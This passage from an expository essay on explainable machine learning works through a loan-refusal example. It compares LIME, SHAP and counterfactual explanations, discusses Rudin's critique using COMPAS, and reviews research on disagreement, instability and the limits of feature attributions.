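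Another weakness is that the variations are random. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this, since points far from the case count for little, but *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) lists instability as a limitation because minor changes in the sample can alter the explanation significantly. According to *ABLE* (2025), variants such as GLIME, CALIME and USLIME are meant to fix this with better sampling. Other methods replace the straight line. HF-LIME, from *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), samples within a ball around the case and fits a surrogate that can curve. It imitated the black boxes with significantly less error than LIME on every dataset and classifier in the study, and its results varied less. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* uses a hybrid of a decision tree and a neural network as the surrogate.

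A more flexible surrogate fits the model better, but it still has to be simple enough for people to understand. If the surrogate is a tree, its size matters as much as it would for a transparent model, and the applicant's path through it may again include conditions that made no difference to the result.

### SHAP: dividing the credit

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat explanation as a problem of dividing credit. Their method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a 1953 idea from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the participants. SHAP treats the features as the participants and divides among them the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output.

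Suppose the lender's black box uses only income and missed payments. If we know nothing about the applicant, the expected output is 0.60, the average over all borrowers. If we know only the income, it is 0.50, and if we know only the missed payments, it is 0.35. With both, we get the model's actual output for the applicant, 0.20. How much of the drop from 0.60 to 0.20 is due to income? That depends on the order in which we learn the facts, so SHAP takes the average over all orders:

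| Order | Change due to income | Change due to missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 | 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30 |
| Missed payments first | 0.20 − 0.35 = −0.15 | 0.35 − 0.60 = −0.25 |
| Average | −0.125 | −0.275 |

The two attributions add up to −0.40, the whole difference. For any number of features, the formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

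where n is the number of features, v(S) is the expected output when we know the features in S, and the sum runs over every set S that doesn't include i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee justify the formula by three properties. Local accuracy means that the attributions and the average output add up to the model's output for the case. Missingness means that a feature missing from the case gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution does not fall. They prove that only Shapley values have all three properties among methods that express the output as a sum of one number per feature.

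An attribution of −0.125 for income is income's share of the gap in predicted probability between this applicant and the average borrower, so it depends on who the other borrowers are. It doesn't mean that a better income would raise the probability by 12.5 points. For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to φᵢ = wᵢ · (xᵢ − average of xᵢ). In the lender's logistic regression, the applicant's income of 30 added 1.2 to the log-odds. For the same model and applicant, the SHAP value of that income is 0.04 × (30 − 45) = −0.6 if the average borrower earns 45, and +0.2 if the average is 25.

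There is a further choice hidden in the words "if we know only the income". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, describe two common ways to compute the expected output when some features are unknown:

- The *conditional* version averages over borrowers who share the known facts: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
- The *interventional* version keeps the known facts and fills in the rest from borrowers in general, whether or not the combination is realistic.

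The conditional and interventional versions agree only if the features are independent. Suppose the model ignores income and returns 0.20 for anyone with two missed payments. Its average output is 0.60 over all borrowers but 0.50 over those who earn 30 thousand, because they miss more payments. For an applicant with that income and two missed payments, the conditional version attributes −0.05 to income and −0.35 to missed payments, while the interventional version attributes 0 and −0.40. An applicant who received the conditional numbers would conclude that income counted against them, even though the model does not use it.

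The interventional version also has a problem. If low earners in the data nearly always miss payments, combining the applicant's income with a random borrower's clean record produces a person unlike anybody in the training data. Molnar and colleagues warn that a model's outputs for such cases can be misleading, since it had little or no similar data to learn from. They add that these cases may still be right for testing how sensitive the model is to a feature. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional version, then offer independence between features as an optional assumption to simplify the computation, which in effect gives the interventional version.

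LIME and SHAP are more closely related than their descriptions suggest. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP is a linear LIME with particular weights. It fits

g = φ₀ + φ₁ · (income known) + φ₂ · (missed payments known)

where each bracket is 1 or 0. The weights force g to be exactly right when we know nothing (0.60) and when we know everything (0.20), and they treat the two cases in between equally. The best fit gives −0.125 and −0.275, the same as averaging over orders. LIME's weights are a rule of thumb. If each unknown feature halved the weight, the same regression would give about −0.133 and −0.283, and g would predict 0.206 for the applicant instead of 0.20.

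The main practical obstacle is the number of combinations. Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) note in *ShapleyOG* that exact values for p features require the expected output for all 2^p sets of known features. That means four expected outputs for two features, but about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ for the 200 engineered features in the earlier example. For tree ensembles, model-specific methods such as TreeSHAP avoid this by using the structure of the trees. For other models, software evaluates a sample of the sets and estimates the rest.

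Newer estimators make better use of each evaluation. Several evaluate each set of features along with the set of remaining features, because only the difference between the two results affects the Shapley values. In the loan example, the differences are 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40 and 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15. Half of their sum is −0.125, the value for income, and half of −0.40 − 0.15 is −0.275, the value for missed payments. OddSHAP uses this fact in a polynomial regression. *PolySHAP* (2026) also replaces Kernel SHAP's linear fit with a polynomial that allows for interactions, and its estimates were more accurate.

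ShapleyOG, from November 2026, uses the results so far to choose which sets to evaluate next. It was as accurate as ShaplEIG, an earlier method of this kind, with up to 1,634 times less overhead. Rundel and colleagues found that it beats estimators with a fixed sampling plan when each evaluation takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations are enough. For a very fast model, a simpler method may still be better. These improvements make the estimate more precise, but the meaning of "unknown" still depends on the lender's choice.

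### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explanations that tell an applicant what would have led to a loan, which neither LIME nor SHAP does directly. Their example is an applicant who was refused with an income of £30,000 and would have got the loan with £45,000. They wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time, without having to know how the model works. They doubted that surrogates like LIME's would help lay people, partly because local models can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance even when there is only one variable.

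To find a counterfactual, an algorithm holds the model fixed and searches for an input x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the desired output and d measures how far x′ is from the real case. The algorithm increases λ until the output is close enough to y′. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between people's values of feature k and the median value. Dividing by it makes a change in income comparable with a change in missed payments. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squares, favours solutions that change only a few features, and these are easier to communicate.

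For the lender's logistic regression, we can do this by hand. The applicant gets the loan if the probability reaches 0.5, which means log-odds of zero:

| Change | Log-odds | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missed payment instead of two | −0.4 | 0.40 | Refused |
| No missed payments | 0.5 | 0.62 | Approved |
| Two missed payments, income of 62.5 | 0 | 0.50 | Approved |
| One missed payment, income of 40 | 0 | 0.50 | Approved |

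The MAD of each feature affects which of the three successful changes is smallest. If the MAD is 1 for missed payments and 8 for income, the clean record is at a distance of 2, the combined change at 2.25 and the higher income at about 4.1, so the search would return the clean record. If incomes vary more and their MAD is 20, the distances are 2, 1.5 and about 1.6, so the search would return the combined change. The applicant would get different advice from the same model because other people's incomes vary more.

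The smallest change is not always the most useful. The applicant can't undo a missed payment, but might be able to find a better-paid job or wait until the record clears. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, chosen partly by what the person can change.

Their experiments also show that a poorly chosen distance measure can produce nonsensical results. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, previous grades and entrance exam scores, then searched for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. With an unscaled distance, the search assigned students fractional and negative values for race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1. When the researchers restricted race to those two values, the search returned a previous grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another.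 Scaling the features brought the grades back into a normal range.

The search still changed black students' race to white, which was evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual which leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the result depends.

### The cost of finding the smallest change

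The logistic regression and a single decision tree are easy cases. With a tree, the lender can work out the smallest change that would move the applicant to each leaf labelled "will repay", then pick the smallest of these. With a forest, the lender has to search combinations of leaves, one from each tree. A hundred trees with 32 leaves each give 32¹⁰⁰ combinations, although most are impossible because their conditions contradict each other.

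*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects the known results on how hard it is to find the smallest change to an input that alters a model's output. For single decision trees and perceptrons (neural networks with a single unit), an algorithm can find this change in polynomial time, meaning time that grows moderately with the size of the problem. For tree ensembles and networks with the common ReLU activation function, the problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP, which most experts doubt.

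The problem is also hard for k-nearest-neighbours models, even though the survey classes them as transparent, if the inputs are yes-or-no features or the distance is a sum of absolute differences. A lender using such a model could easily show an applicant the most similar past borrowers, but might struggle to identify the smallest change that would alter the decision.

Settling for an approximate answer doesn't help in the worst case. Artelt and colleagues study the problem of minimizing Wachter and colleagues' formula, which combines prediction error with the size of the change. They prove that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best one. This holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, sums of trees and k-NN. The theorems apply to yes-or-no inputs, and much less is known about continuous features such as income.

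These results concern the hardest possible models, and those lenders use may be much easier. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, found provably smallest changes for realistic forests within seconds. Their method uses the fact that trees only compare features with thresholds. If a forest tests income only at 25, 40 and 55, it treats all incomes between 40 and 55 alike, so the search considers four intervals instead of infinitely many incomes. A general-purpose solver then rules out combinations that contradict each other or can't lead to approval.

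Khouna and colleagues tested this on ten datasets, with 100 trees of depth five as the standard setting. When the trees voted with probabilities, the median search time was 3.4 seconds on a German credit dataset and 3.1 seconds on a credit card dataset. Each search had a 15-minute limit, and the method proved its answer optimal in almost all cases. Heuristics are an alternative that searches quickly but doesn't guarantee an optimal answer. Earlier studies had found that they can recommend changes more than ten times larger than necessary, and some applicants may get much worse advice than others.

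Even a provably smallest change can describe an unlikely person. A separate outlier-detection model classified only 68% and 70% of the solutions on the two credit datasets as plausible. When the researchers required plausibility, all the solutions were plausible, but the median times rose to between 12 and 13 seconds. The researchers didn't set rules for each dataset about which features a person could really change, so a lender would have to add those.

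Artelt and colleagues suggest it may be reasonable to accept a counterfactual with sensible properties rather than search for the best one, since heuristics often produce useful results. They make an exception for applications that need exact answers, where the choice of model may have to depend on whether those answers can be computed. Judging by the timings, a lender using a forest of moderate size doesn't have to make this compromise.

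### One method under several headings

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues put LIME under two of their six types of post-hoc explanation. It is an explanation by simplification because it builds a simpler model, and a local explanation because that model is valid only near one case. It could also count as a feature relevance explanation, because the weights of the linear model are scores for the features, and as a visual explanation, because Ribeiro and colleagues present those weights as a bar chart.

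The overlap arises because the six types don't divide explanations by a single criterion. "Simplification" is a technique and "local" is a scope. "Text" and "visual" describe how the result looks, and "feature relevance" describes what it measures. Any explanation has a technique, a scope and a form, so most methods will fit several types. Which one an author picks is partly a matter of emphasis, and authors differ:

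| Method | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | Molnar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Simplification and local | Simplification | Local, feature effects |
| SHAP | Feature relevance | Feature relevance | Local, feature effects |
| Counterfactuals | Feature relevance | Local | Local, feature effects |

Belle and Papantonis adopted the survey's six types but classified counterfactuals differently. They also put feature tweaking, which likewise looks for a small change that would reverse a prediction, under feature relevance. Wachter and colleagues claimed that counterfactuals lie outside all earlier classifications because they describe how a decision depends on external facts without describing the model's internal logic.

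The types are still useful for searching the literature, which was one of the survey's purposes, but they are less suitable for comparing methods. LIME and SHAP appear under different headings, although Kernel SHAP and linear LIME run the same kind of regression with different weights. This also makes counts of papers by type unreliable. The survey reports similar numbers of publications on simplification and feature relevance, but moving LIME and its variants from simplification to feature relevance would change that.

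Sarpong and Commey propose describing attribution methods by their assumptions instead, such as what it means for a feature to be absent, what the method compares the case with, and which variations count as nearby. Two lenders could both use SHAP to provide a "feature relevance" explanation for the same model and applicant. If the model ignores income, one could report that income had no influence and the other that it lowered the score by five points.

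## Do post-hoc explanations describe what the model does?

A post-hoc explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes what the model computes. The best-known argument against such explanations is that none can be completely faithful. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) treats an explanation as a second model meant to reproduce most of a black box's behaviour. If it reproduced all of that behaviour, the two models would be the same and nobody would need the original. An explanation that reproduces only some of it must be wrong for some inputs.

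Rudin gives the example of a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. She argues that if nobody knows which 10% of cases it gets wrong, people can trust neither the explanations nor the black box.

A lender can partly check this, because it has both models. It can run them on the refused applicant and discard the surrogate's explanation if the outputs differ. But 90% is an average, and the surrogate may agree with the model much less often on refusals. If the lender's random forest refuses 10% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everybody agrees with it 90% of the time and is wrong about every refusal.

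Even a surrogate that makes almost the same predictions as the black box may not describe what the model does, because it can use different features. Rudin considers this a more important problem.

### The COMPAS score

Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the score was biased against black defendants, and said a statistical test had "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, age and gender. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, disputed the analysis. The score draws on 137 questions, and ProPublica noted that race is not one of them.

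ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the test, a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The regression used race, age, gender, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge, and reoffending within two years to predict whether a defendant's COMPAS score was medium or high rather than low. The weight for black defendants was 0.477. For a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge and no earlier or later offences, this raises the probability of a medium or high score from about 18% to 26%, which matches ProPublica's figure of "45 percent more likely".

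Rudin treats the regression as a surrogate for COMPAS. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in all the datasets she has used, so a surrogate could predict the score fairly well with the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history.

*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reconstructs part of the COMPAS score. Northpointe's documentation describes the score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and several subscales, which would put the lowest scores at each age on a straight line. They lay on a curve instead, falling by 0.056 points a year up to age 33 and by 0.021 points a year after 50. The researchers subtracted this curve and trained models to predict the remainder, with and without race as a feature. Race made little difference, with boosted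 trees having a typical error of 0.506 when race was included and 0.520 when it was not. The researchers hypothesised that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are accounted for.

Only Northpointe could verify this. The researchers had none of the answers to the 12 questions about work and education or the 10 about substance abuse, and they thought these answers were highly correlated with race. Their reconstruction is also a surrogate. They criticise ProPublica for assuming that the score changes linearly with age, but ProPublica's published table uses three age bands. The bands reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the regression treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old alike. Black defendants in the data tend to be younger, so the weight for race may still include some of the effect of age.

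The example supports Rudin's point that a surrogate's weights don't show which features the original model uses, but it doesn't show that COMPAS is fair. ProPublica also found that, among defendants who didn't reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. This comparison doesn't depend on the regression.

### Partial and wrong explanations

Rudin's argument works against surrogates because they are meant to stand in for the model. It also applies to LIME, whose straight line stands in for the model near one case. Other explanations are much narrower. For example, the lender could tell the applicant that the logistic regression would have returned 0.62 if they had missed no payments. This is true, and anyone who can run the model can check it, but it describes the model's output for only one set of inputs.

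Rudin separately objects that partial explanations can leave out too much to make sense. In her example, an image classifier is given a picture of a dog, and the map of the regions that count as evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Such a map may correctly show where the relevant pixels are, but it doesn't show how the network uses them. This objection is about the map's usefulness, and how useful a partial explanation is can depend on its purpose.

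Rudin proposed calling most post-hoc explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead. The word "summary" suits SHAP well, because an exactly computed SHAP value accurately describes averages of the model's outputs. People make mistakes when they infer something else from it.

Rudin's remedy is to use an interpretable model instead. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts her criticism but argues that many fields no longer have that option, since nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. A lender with three features per applicant can still use an interpretable model.

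### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

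The researchers then measured disagreement between six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on gradients. They compared, for example, what share of the top features two explanations had in common, and what share also had the same rank and sign. They used four datasets:

- **COMPAS**, with seven features. For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants, which means that features near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other.
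- **German loan applicants**, with 20 features. Disagreement was generally stronger than on COMPAS.
- **News articles**, with words as features. Most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.
- **Photographs**. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well when they scored the same patches of an image, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found a similar pattern in credit risk. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but the feature LIME ranked first was eleventh for SHAP.

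It is tempting to conclude that at least one of two conflicting explanations must be wrong. Sarpong and Commey reply that the methods usually compute different quantities, so there is no reason to expect agreement. The lender's logistic regression is a good test, because we know its formula. These are three scores for the applicant's income of 30 thousand euros, all in log-odds:

| Method | Score for income | What it means |
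|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +0.04 | An extra thousand euros would raise the log-odds by 0.04 |
| Gradient × input | +1.2 | Income adds 1.2 to the sum |
| SHAP, if the average borrower earns 45 | −0.6 | Income adds 0.6 less than it does for the average borrower |

All three scores are correct, although they differ in size and one has the opposite sign. Krishna and colleagues also found disagreement on logistic regressions, where model complexity can't be the cause. Disagreement is therefore weak evidence that explanations are unfaithful, and better evidence that "the importance of income" has no single meaning. A lender that reports such a number without defining it may mislead the applicant.

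Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking whether two methods explain the same output, and whether they group features and treat unknown ones in the same way. They consider disagreement informative only if the methods also share settings such as the comparison case and the way they vary the inputs. *XALIGN* (2026) is less strict, treating agreement between methods as evidence of a real pattern in the model and disagreement as a reason for caution. On German credit data, TreeSHAP and LIME both gave positive scores to the youngest applicants, but KernelSHAP did not fully confirm this. Caution about disagreement seems sensible, but agreement may only mean that the methods share an assumption.

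In practice, people seem to choose between conflicting explanations by habit. Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on. The most common reasons were the method's theory or publication date (33%) and a match with intuition (32%). Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts at work, seven had a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to resolve them and only two suggested measuring a property such as faithfulness. Intuition is a particularly risky guide because useful explanations can be surprising. LIME, for example, revealed that the newsgroup classifier relied on unexpected words like "Posting".

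### When explanations change

Critics also object that explanations are unstable, because a small change in the input can greatly alter them even if the prediction stays the same. Leonelli calls this a structural consequence of approximating a complex function with a simpler one. But some models' behavior also changes abruptly. If a decision tree tests whether income is below 40, a faithful explanation may well differ between incomes of 39.9 and 40.1.

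Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. Patel trained a random forest on US census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. Without changing the forest, Patel then rounded each person's age to the middle of a band before entering it, using three, five or ten bands set in two ways. With three bands, the average age moved by 6.4 years. Patel used SHAP and LIME to explain the predictions for the same 120 people with exact and with rounded ages, and repeated each explanation several times because both methods rely on random samples.

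The rounding reversed at most 5.8% of the predictions, but between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the bands, kept the same prediction while their SHAP score for age changed by a large amount. A change counted as large if it exceeded 95% of the differences between repeated runs on the exact ages. The order of the features hardly changed. For LIME, the change in the score exceeded the ordinary variation between runs in only two of the six conditions, so researchers who had not repeated the runs could easily have mistaken noise for an effect.

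Patel also proved that rounding has the same effect on KernelSHAP as asking about a person with the rounded age and comparing them with others whose ages are rounded. The new scores may therefore be as faithful as the old ones, because the forest received different inputs. But developers often round data for unrelated reasons and rarely record the rounding alongside the explanation. An applicant could get different KernelSHAP scores from two lenders with the same forest and have no way to find out why.

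Explanations can also change when a lender retrains its model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models that make the same predictions can have different SHAP explanations. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once if the features are collinear (so closely related that the data can't separate their effects). The proof assumes that some equally good models rely on the features differently.

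The two loan formulas from the discussion of GAMs show why. One used only income and the other only the address, but both fitted the past cases equally well. A faithful ranking therefore changes between them, putting income above the address for the first formula and below it for the second. A ranking that stays the same is unfaithful to one of them, unless it leaves the two features unranked.

### What an attribution can't tell an applicant

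The refused applicant probably wants to know whether a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of methods can't reliably answer questions of this kind. The class consists of methods with two properties:

- *Completeness*, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy: the attributions add up to the gap between the model's output for the case and its average over a comparison group.
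- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a comparison case to the real one.

Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether the model's output rises or falls as income increases. Let the sensitivity be the guaranteed probability of reporting a fall when there is one, and the specificity the guaranteed probability of not reporting a fall when the output rises. The theorem states that

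specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for each and so reaches this limit. No rule based on the attribution can guarantee anything better.

The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the case, and the comparison group must include some values outside the range the question is about. Second, the user must be unable to rule out models that behave in either of the two ways near the case and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough to behave like this.

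To see why, suppose the model uses only income and returns 0.20 for the applicant and 0.60 on average. Completeness then requires the attribution to be −0.40, whether the output rises steadily with income or first falls between 30 and 35 and rises only after that. We can give two models the same attribution just by adjusting their outputs for people who earn much more or much less than the applicant.

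"Guaranteed" here means in the worst case among all the models the user considers possible. If the user knows that the model is linear, the problem does not arise. In the lender's regression, anyone who knows the average income can calculate the weight from the SHAP value: −0.6 / (30 − 45) = 0.04.

The failures also occur outside contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied very simple functions of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. Under a condition on the comparison group, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time.

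They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each, they trained ten neural networks and explained 20 cases. To find the right answer, they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range and ran the network on the results. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on the image data.

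People read a SHAP value as the effect of changing a feature, which is a mistake even when the value is correct. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions can fail even for extremely simple functions when the features in one group are correlated, and suggests scoring groups of features instead.

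### How much an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask more generally whether an explanation reveals anything about the model beyond the prediction itself. They start with all the models that a user considers possible. The prediction for the applicant rules out some of these, and the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if the models left after it can produce fewer patterns of predictions on some random sample of cases than the models left after the prediction alone. Otherwise, the explanation places no new limits on how the model treats any finite sample.

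Besides gradients, SHAP and counterfactuals, they study *anchors*. An anchor is a rule that the applicant meets, such as "at least two missed payments and an income under 40". It comes with a precision, which is the share of people meeting the rule who get the same result as the applicant.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slope | the slope is limited and can't change abruptly |
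| SHAP (interventional) | a decision tree of any depth, or a GAM with such trees as its curves | the model is a tree with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | the model is a tree with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | the model is a tree, whatever its depth |
| Ordinary counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the model is a tree with a known maximum depth |
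| Counterfactual with the smallest possible change | – | the model is a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The theorems assume that the features are continuous, which strictly excludes counts such as missed payments, and that every region of possible inputs has some chance of occurring. They also assume exact computation, so sampling errors could only make the explanations worse. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, if any anchors used don't overlap.

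The result for GAMs is surprising because interventional SHAP gives the exact height of each curve at the applicant's values, relative to that curve's average. But if the curves can have any shape, the height at an income of 30 doesn't limit the height at 30.01.

The same problem affects the counterfactual about missed payments. By the time the applicant has a clean record, they will have lived at the address for longer, say four years instead of three. In the logistic regression, the extra year raises the probability to about 0.65, and they get the loan. In a forest, the extra year could lead to a refusal, even though the counterfactual was true for an applicant with exactly three years at the address.

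These results are too pessimistic about lenders in one respect, because a lender knows how deep its trees are and could disclose the depth. The standard is also lenient, since an explanation counts as informative if it rules out anything at all on some sample. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, and leave measuring how much information an explanation contains to future work. They also accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs, where a wrong guess does little harm.

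### Explanations that people can check

One reply to these results is to decide on a question before choosing a method. Molnar and colleagues recommend stating the goal in detail before any analysis, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that running the model repeatedly can then be enough. Suppose we want to know whether the output ever departs from its current value by at least ε as one feature increases by up to δ. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, any bump of height ε has to be about 2ε/L wide. A random test point hits it with probability 2ε/(Lδ), so n runs of the model find it with probability

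1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a success rate of 92%. This method never reports an effect where there is none, but it requires a known limit on how fast the output changes. The number of runs needed also grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. In an example with ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues needed about 20,000 runs for a success rate above 90%.

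A second reply is to use explanations with a guarantee. An anchor without exceptions is correct for everyone who meets its conditions, and so are the guaranteed reasons that Marques-Silva and Ignatiev require. Such a rule can be much shorter than the model, which is a counterexample to Rudin's claim that an explanation must either equal the model or be wrong. A counterfactual can also come with a guarantee that no smaller change would reverse the decision. Günther and colleagues write that no practical implementation offers this guarantee, but Khouna and colleagues' search does for forests of moderate size, usually within seconds.

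Only a proof can guarantee that a rule has no exceptions. If a lender tests a rule on 1,000 random applicants who meet it and the forest refuses them all, the lender can be 95% confident only that no more than about 0.3% of such applicants are exceptions. By the theorem on anchors, even a few exceptions make the rule uninformative for trees of any depth, because they could be anywhere, including right next to the applicant whose refusal the rule is meant to explain. This standard is very strict, and many people would find a rule with 99.7% precision useful.

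Researchers have also developed tests of faithfulness for explanations without guarantees, but their results can be misleading. For LIME, a common test is how well the straight line fits the model's outputs near the case. In Patel's experiment, that fit stayed almost constant while the scores moved. Krishna and colleagues describe another test, which removes the features rated most important in an explanation, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy it loses. But the retrained model is different from the one that refused the applicant, and it may use a correlated feature in place of a missing one. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* proposes a reliability score for how consistent explanations are across models with the same predictions. This score tests whether an explanation reflects a pattern in the data, so an explanation can score poorly even if it describes the lender's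 own model perfectly.

A more direct test is to compare a specific claim with the model's outputs, as Bilodeau and colleagues did. This requires access to the model, which the lender has and the applicant usually doesn't. The difference in access matters because a party with an interest in the outcome can influence which explanation people see.

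## Do transparent models predict less well?

A lender could avoid most of these problems with a transparent model, because the model itself would be the explanation. The usual objection is that such a model would be worse at predicting who repays. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues state flatly in their introduction that developers have to trade a model's performance against its transparency.

Later in the survey, Arrieta et al. are more careful and accept that complex models aren't inherently more accurate, particularly when the data are well structured and the features are good. They expect a trade-off when the function to be learned is complex, the data cover a wide range of possible values, and there are enough cases to train a complex model. They illustrate it with a "tentative" curve, inspired by Gunning's work for DARPA, on which performance falls as interpretability rises. They also endorse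 guidelines under which developers consider standard interpretable models first.

Rudin calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. DARPA's 2016 call for proposals included a curve showing such a trade-off, but she points out that the curve was not based on data and its axes have no units. It is also unclear what experiment could produce it. Comparing the 1984 CART decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network, for example, would partly measure 34 years of progress in algorithms.

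Her other objection is that the curve assumes a fixed dataset. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and processing it again. The most accurate models were sparse ones with meaningful features. Post-hoc methods can provide some of this benefit too, as LIME did for the newsgroup classifier, but a comparison on a fixed dataset doesn't measure it.

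The two positions are closer than the word "myth" suggests. If T is the set of transparent models and M the set of all models, then

lowest error in M ≤ lowest error in T

because M includes everything in T. A restriction can't improve the best possible model. But lenders don't have the best possible model of either kind. They have models trained on a limited number of past borrowers, and the more flexible ones may overfit. Either kind may then do better on new applicants, so the size of the gap has to come from experiments.

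### A short rule list against COMPAS

Rudin's best-known example is a rule list that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

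On the Broward County data, this list had similar true and false positive rates to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. An algorithm called CORELS learned the list from the data. CORELS balances accuracy against the number of rules, and it can prove that no other list in its search space strikes a better balance. For these data, that took less than a minute.

The long list of inputs also makes data-entry errors more likely. If people enter 1% of the fields incorrectly, the chance of at least one mistake in a form with 130 fields is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Rudin argues that such errors can make a complicated model less accurate in use than it was in testing.

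However, the comparison is weaker evidence about complexity than it seems. Rudin writes that experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if the company published it. The example therefore shows that a short rule list can match a secret score, but not that it can match the best black box anyone could train on the same records. For that, Rudin relies on other studies, in which standard and interpretable machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

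Rudin also cites a 2018 FICO competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted whether borrowers would default, and then explain it. She reports that interpretable models performed just as well as black boxes on FICO's data. Her own team entered an additive model instead and won the FICO Recognition Prize.

### Larger comparisons

A few successes by transparent models could reflect a lucky choice of problems. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* cites a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, which focused on GAMs, as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between transparency and accuracy, but criticises its narrow set of datasets.

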